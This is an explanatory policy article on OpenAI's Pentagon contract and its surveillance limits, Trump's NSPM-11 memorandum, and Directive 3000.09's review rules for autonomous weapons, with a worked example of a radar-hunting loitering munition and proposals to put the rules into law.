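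The wording OpenAI published also prohibits unconstrained monitoring of Americans' private information. A spokesperson said this means the Pentagon cannot use the system on Americans' data "in a bulk, open-ended, or generalized way". If the signed contract matches that description, it would block the project in the example above, despite the "all lawful purposes" language. How much the prohibition limits the Pentagon depends largely on who decides what counts as "unconstrained".

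Critics doubt that the limits will hold. One told Fortune (2026) that nothing OpenAI had released would stop the Pentagon from changing the policies the contract cites. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to those policies as they stand today. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* says this argument seems dubious on the public evidence.

In early March OpenAI published revised language for its Pentagon contract meant to rule out domestic surveillance, though sources said the two sides had not yet signed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept (2026) that the word "intentional" in the new terms was a "get out of jail free card". An agency could presumably collect Americans' data in bulk while pursuing a foreign target and call the collection unintentional.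 Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, did not believe the contract kept Pentagon spy agencies such as the NSA from using the models, because the agencies would need them in the war with Iran. Carson is not neutral, since he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

OpenAI puts more weight on its technical safeguards. It says that its models run only in the cloud, that it keeps control of its own safety software, and that its security-cleared staff stay involved. Cloud-only operation limits the use of the models in autonomous weapons, since a drone that loses its radio link cannot reach a data center, but it does not limit surveillance, which analysts can carry out from an office.

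The safety software matters because a model can refuse a request even when the contract permits it. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a contract document the department released under the lawsuit called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI says the department proposed the phrase in a draft and removed it when the company objected, and the Pentagon says no active contract with OpenAI contains it. Officials blacked out the matching passage in the later agreement for classified networks, so outsiders cannot check whether the phrase appears there. Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon had asked for fewer refusals as well as fewer contractual limits.

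Much less information is available about the other suppliers. In September, The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release their classified-network contracts.

### Trump's rule against switching systems off

On 5 June 2026 Trump extended part of the Pentagon's position to all national security agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs them to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend. Suppliers must also be unable to materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

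As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policies. The rule also covers subcontractors. An agency head can grant an exception of up to one year, for example to keep a critical mission running or to test a system, and must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days.

Trump did not mention usage policies in these provisions. A company that openly negotiates a limit before signing has not disabled anything, and one refusal is hardly a repeated pattern. But an agency could read the text more broadly, and a supplier that wants to keep its contracts has reason to avoid a dispute over its meaning.

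The rule could also weaken OpenAI's strongest safeguard, which is running the model in its own cloud behind safety software that it controls. This seems to give OpenAI exactly the ability to "prevent use" that Trump wants agencies to rule out. The two sides could solve this by letting the government approve the safety software and any changes to it, but OpenAI could then no longer enforce its red lines alone.

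### Who should draw the line

The department's case is partly about democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut off funding, but the head of an AI company is unelected. Some critics of military AI share this concern. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept it was troubling that private corporations were making decisions about warfare, including about guardrails, "that are ultimately state obligations".

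But the Pentagon can also address the "one private company" problem by using more suppliers. Once it has seven or eight, a restriction from one of them is an inconvenience, because officials can take the work elsewhere. The "any lawful use" clause matters most if several leading suppliers insist on the same limit. The companies would then have a veto, but their agreement would also be a sign that the people who know the models best think a use is unsafe.

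Critics answer that "lawful" is a weaker limit than it sounds. Amodei argues that the law has not caught up with AI's capacity for mass surveillance. Congress wrote most of the relevant law when joining millions of records took so much labor that few agencies would try it. The executive branch also interprets the law first, often in secret, and people who never learn that an agency has analyzed their data are unlikely to sue. These objections are strongest for domestic surveillance and weaker for ordinary battlefield tasks such as planning fuel deliveries, to which a supplier has little reason to object.

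Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks that Trump settled who controls a deployed system but left open "who gets to draw that line" on its uses. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Horowitz, he says it could be the AI lab, the executive branch through its own reading of "lawful", the courts or Congress. He favors Congress, and wants it to write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into statute. That would help only if lawmakers also defined what is unlawful, because a ban on "unlawful" surveillance would not by itself change the rules on buying bulk data.

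Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology policy at the Pentagon under Biden, sees more continuity than change in NSPM-11 and approves of its emphasis on commanders' responsibility. He has doubts about the people who will apply it, because accountability depends on officials who respect institutional checks. He also asks how the country gains by losing a leading AI company's technology. Toh and Mullins would reduce the government's dependence on private AI companies by having it rebuild its own capacity to develop and oversee key parts of its AI, above all its data systems. That would take years, and in the meantime the military would still need some rules for the models it rents.

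In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington privacy group, objects that Trump removed limits without supplying new ones, leaving agencies with little instruction on how to protect rights. NSPM-11 replaced a Biden memorandum whose accompanying framework prohibited certain uses of AI, identified high-impact uses for extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk. Trump did order a new governance policy for national security systems within 90 days, which could restore some of that detail.

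EPIC also objects to the reference to the privacy of "American citizens", because constitutional and privacy protections extend to noncitizens in the United States. A presidential memorandum cannot take those rights away, but officials will use its wording when they rewrite their own rules. A lawful permanent resident whose phone records are in a commercial database could then have less protection than a citizen in the same database.

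## Human judgment in weapons: Directive 3000.09 and the order to revise it

OpenAI's contract for classified networks relies on existing law and Pentagon policy to rule out fully autonomous weapons. The main Pentagon policy on the subject, Directive 3000.09, sets conditions a weapon must meet and names the officials who must approve it, but it does not ban any type of weapon. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the first version in November 2012. Hicks approved the current one on 25 January 2023, and Trump ordered another revision in June 2026.

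### Who picks the target

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sorts weapons by who chooses the target, not by how sophisticated their software is. An autonomous weapon system is one that, once someone switches it on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". Some are "operator-supervised", meaning a person can stop an attack but the weapon does not need approval to begin one.

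A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. It may do nearly everything else alone, including tracking possible targets, ranking them and timing the shot. Many homing missiles are semi-autonomous.

A specific target group is something like a particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank does not count, so a drone sent to destroy any tank of a given model is autonomous, even though a human chose the model.

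The directive covers both lethal and non-lethal weapons. It excludes cyber tools, unarmed vehicles, mines and anything that is not a weapon system. A chatbot that suggests targets to an analyst seems to fall outside it.

### What "appropriate" asks for

The directive's central rule requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It mainly governs design and leaves the amount of judgment open. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The judgment concerns how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and a commander can exercise it hours before the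 strike.

The vagueness was deliberate, and there is a decent argument for it. A ship's crew under missile attack has seconds to respond, while a planner choosing a building to bomb may have days. One fixed standard would be too strict for the crew or too loose for the planner. But the vagueness also means that outsiders can hardly ever show that a particular weapon breaks the rule.

The rules on testing are firmer. Every covered weapon must undergo realistic trials against an enemy who adapts, and testers must look for unanticipated behavior. If a weapon cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or request more operator input. AI systems need further tests to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram them. These requirements apply however a weapon is acquired, so the fast-track programs that worry the Pentagon's operational testers are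 not exempt on paper. But the operational test office sets the standards for realistic trials, and Hegseth has cut most of its civilian posts.

Hicks also wrote all five AI Ethical Principles into the directive in full, including "equitable". The directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with them and with the 2022 Pathway. Speaking at SpaceX, Hegseth rejected "equitable AI", but this did not change the directive's text.

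### A loitering munition goes through the process

Suppose the Army wants a loitering munition, a small drone that circles over an area and then dives onto a target. The Army would use it to destroy mobile air-defense radars where jamming cuts the drone's radio link.

In the simplest design, an operator watches the video, picks one radar and lets the drone steer itself through the final dive. That weapon is semi-autonomous. It needs testing, a legal review and a design that leaves room for human judgment, but the directive doesn't require senior officials to approve it.

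Now suppose the Army wants to launch the drone into an area ten kilometers wide, where for 40 minutes it may attack any radar of a certain model. No operator has selected a particular radar, so the weapon is autonomous and needs senior approval twice. A working group with members from the testing, legal, policy and AI offices can advise the Army on whether the weapon needs a review and what problems to expect.

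The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree before formal development begins. They check, among other things, that commanders will be able to exercise judgment, that the drone will stay within its assigned area and 40-minute limit, and that the plan accounts for risks to anything that isn't a target. They also want test plans, a plan for meeting the AI Ethical Principles, and a preliminary legal review.

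Testers would then try the drone against jamming, decoys and civilian radars that look similar. Before the Army can field the drone, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the research chief on the three-member panel, which then looks for results instead of plans. Operators must have training and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Someone must be monitoring for changes in the environment or the data that could cause failures. Lawyers must have completed a full review.

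After both reviews, a commander decides that the search area contains enemy radars and few civilians, and orders the launch, but nobody approves the drone's dive onto its target. If the Army later wants the drone to attack trucks, it will probably have to go through both reviews again.

Four classes of weapon skip the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attack, provided they fire at equipment and not people;
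- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles, again only against equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

In 2023, Biden's Pentagon added the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the exemption made an armed robot dog easier to develop. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision, called the new text "not a major policy change" when he presented it to reporters (Breaking Defense, 2023).

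In cases of "urgent military need", any official on either panel can ask the deputy secretary to waive the senior reviews. The waiver does not cover the testing rules or the requirement for human judgment. In an emergency, the Pentagon could therefore put the radar-hunting drone into service without the three signatures, but the rules would still require tests.

### "Meaningful human control" and "always in the loop"

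The directive's policy and definitions do not contain the phrase "meaningful human control", though people often use it to describe the American standard. The phrase suggests tighter control over the weapon than the directive requires. The radar-hunting drone could meet the American standard even if no one could contact it after launch, which many campaigners for meaningful human control would object to. According to an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence does use the phrase, but qualifies it with "context-appropriate human involvement".

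The Pentagon has added to the confusion. In June 2026 an unnamed official told the Washington news outlet NOTUS that military policy included "ensuring a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official also said Directive 3000.09's position was that a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", NOTUS reported in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

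This is wrong by the usual meaning of "human in the loop." The Congressional Research Service applies that phrase to semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" to supervised ones and "out of the loop" to fully autonomous ones. The directive allows all three, and its reviews exist largely because some weapons will choose targets without an operator. The official may have meant that a person always decides to launch and that the chain of command is accountable for the result. The directive supports that claim, but a reader of the quotation would still think that a person approves each target.

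Current practice might match the official's statement even though the policy does not require it. There are no public reports of the United States fielding an offensive weapon that picks its own targets, but the department has not flatly denied fielding one. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the Pentagon could not discuss the review process for any particular weapon. Congress should know more, because a law for fiscal 2025 requires an annual report to the defense committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

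### Could the January memo reach the reviews?

Hegseth neither named nor rescinded Directive 3000.09 in the January memo. Two of his orders could affect it all the same.

The Barrier Removal Board can waive "non-statutory requirements". Read literally, that includes the directive's senior reviews, which are department policy rather than law. However, the directive already lets the deputy secretary waive the reviews, only for urgent needs, and a general memo does not obviously override that procedure. The research chief, who oversees the board, is also one of the officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development.

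A fiscal 2026 law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver issued under the directive. If the board issued a waiver under the January memo instead, the department's lawyers might argue that it didn't have to notify Congress. There is no public evidence that the board has tried this.

Hegseth's order to bring AI guidance into line could change what weapons reviewers look for without any change to Directive 3000.09 itself. The order went to the CDAO, which could not simply rewrite the directive because it belongs to the under secretary for policy. But the CDAO could rewrite the 2022 Pathway, which reviewers have to check weapons against and which the directive relies on for its definition of "robust AI". The CDAO also issues the guidance on testing AI in weapons.

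### Trump's 90-day order

In NSPM-11, his memorandum of 5 June 2026, Trump told Hegseth to issue an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review the directive every year after that. The memorandum gives little guidance on what the update should contain. The update should follow the memorandum's general policies and make sure that the department adopts AI deliberately, choosing systems that "respect the chain of command". Trump did not tell Hegseth whether to keep the senior reviews.

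One of those general policies is that AI systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", which resembles Esper's governable principle but doesn't explicitly mention switching a system off. Robustness includes performance outside the conditions a system was designed for. In that respect it goes further than the reliable principle, since Esper asked for testing only within defined uses.

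The memorandum is weaker on the use of force. The phrase "human judgment" does not appear in it. Commanders "remain responsible and accountable" for a set of obligations, but those concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. Elsewhere Trump praises an unbroken chain of command and criticizes rival powers for paying little regard to "appropriate human oversight". These passages give officials some support for keeping the old standard but don't require them to keep it. He also ordered a classified annex, which may deal with weapons.

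The deadline passed on 3 September, and no revised directive appears to have become public by early December 2026. The 2023 text therefore remains the latest known version, and it cannot be compared clause by clause with a revision. The law gives the Pentagon 30 days to notify the defense committees of any change and explain it, so Congress may learn of a new directive before the public does.

On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, with "service-like authorities" to speed the adoption of drones and robots across the forces (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A memo of 30 November set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for sending Trump a nominee to lead it and 1 October 2027 for beginning initial operations (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The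 plans do not change Directive 3000.09, which applies to every part of the department. But the command could soon send many more weapons to the same few reviewers, which would give the department a practical reason to shorten the review process.

### What the revision should fix

Horowitz, who saw more continuity than change in NSPM-11, thinks an update makes sense because the technology moves so fast. He told NOTUS that he and his colleagues wrote the 2023 version to adapt to new technology, and he is not especially worried about changes because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He worries more about trust between the White House and Congress. In his half of the commentary with Nguyen, he describes a breakdown in that trust over AI and growing concern that parts of the administration might not feel bound by rules that Congress sets.

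No commander wants a drone that attacks its own side, so commanders' interest in reliability is a good reason for confidence about friendly fire. It is less reassuring about judgment over what to strike, because a drone could reliably hit every radar of the right model, including one beside a hospital.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, is more alarmed. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked how a revised directive would prevent friendly fire, whether enemies might manipulate hastily fielded weapons into harming civilians, and whether the department had assigned staff to deal with such harm. He argued that the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country after a single incident. He asked for answers by 26 June and had received none when NOTUS interviewed him a week after he sent the letter. He told NOTUS that taking humans out of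 decisions in the kill chain makes it "easier to kill people" and so easier to go to war. The 2023 directive already lets a weapon make the last of those decisions. His letter makes a better case than his interview because it focuses on the tests and reviews that a rushed revision could weaken.

In Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), Noah Tan calls for clearer definitions. He imagines a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may hunt them one by one, or whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible for an unlawful strike. Tan suggests that a category as broad as "any armored vehicle" might be too loose to count as a specific target group. The directive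 already settles that point by excluding general classes of target, but it leaves a gap in the case of the scattered tanks.

He also shows that much depends on how a military chooses to use a weapon. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each attack. Under the directive, a drone like that could avoid senior review if the department intended to use it only with an operator making that decision and gave it no autonomous mode. Commanders may not later use it as an autonomous weapon without approval. When the difference is a software setting, though, the rule's effectiveness depends on how well access to that setting is controlled.

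The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, has published a more ambitious proposal, *Defining Autonomy* by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande. They argue that the Pentagon still pictures an autonomous weapon as a drone or a missile, although the important decisions are moving into software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs many drones at once. They would count such software as a weapon system if it can select and engage targets without a human. They also want the United States to start experimenting with autonomy now, because Russia is learning from its use of autonomous drones in Ukraine.

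Their main point is persuasive, since it makes little sense to review each drone and ignore the program that chooses targets for all of them. But they also say that the directive should cover "any agent" in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which is far broader and could include route planners and supply software. Their narrower definition would not cover a tool that only recommends targets for a person to approve, which is how AI reportedly helped American forces in Iran. Early in that war the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school, reportedly because of outdated data. If a person approved that target based on bad information, a wider definition of autonomous weapons would not have helped.

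### Putting the rules into law

Horowitz and Nguyen both want Congress to act, and Nguyen wants lawmakers to adopt the new weapons rules once the Pentagon has issued them. The Senate Armed Services Committee has already drafted an annual defense bill that would write the existing human judgment standard and review process into statute. It finished the draft on 10 June 2026, five days after Trump's order, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The Barrier Removal Board could not waive these requirements if Congress made them law.

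The Senate text is also more specific than the directive. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include ways to intervene or stop an attack, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would have to track failures and near misses. AI could not make any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The radar-hunting drone might have difficulty meeting the supervision rule, depending on how officials read it, because the drone is designed to work after losing its radio link. The bill still does not specify how much judgment is appropriate.

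The committee's Republican majority accepted this language, most of which came from a bill by the Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The same draft supports autonomous weapons, urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology and calls for a dedicated robotics command. The House Armed Services Committee approved its own version on 5 June. It instructs the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but leaves far more of the detail to the department.

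Liang thought it was uncertain whether the full Congress would pass the Senate provisions, and they do not appear to have become law by early December. The Pentagon's 30 November memo on the Autonomous Warfare Command suggests that at least the provisions on a new command had not, because officials still planned to consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of December. If no legislation came, officials wrote, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".
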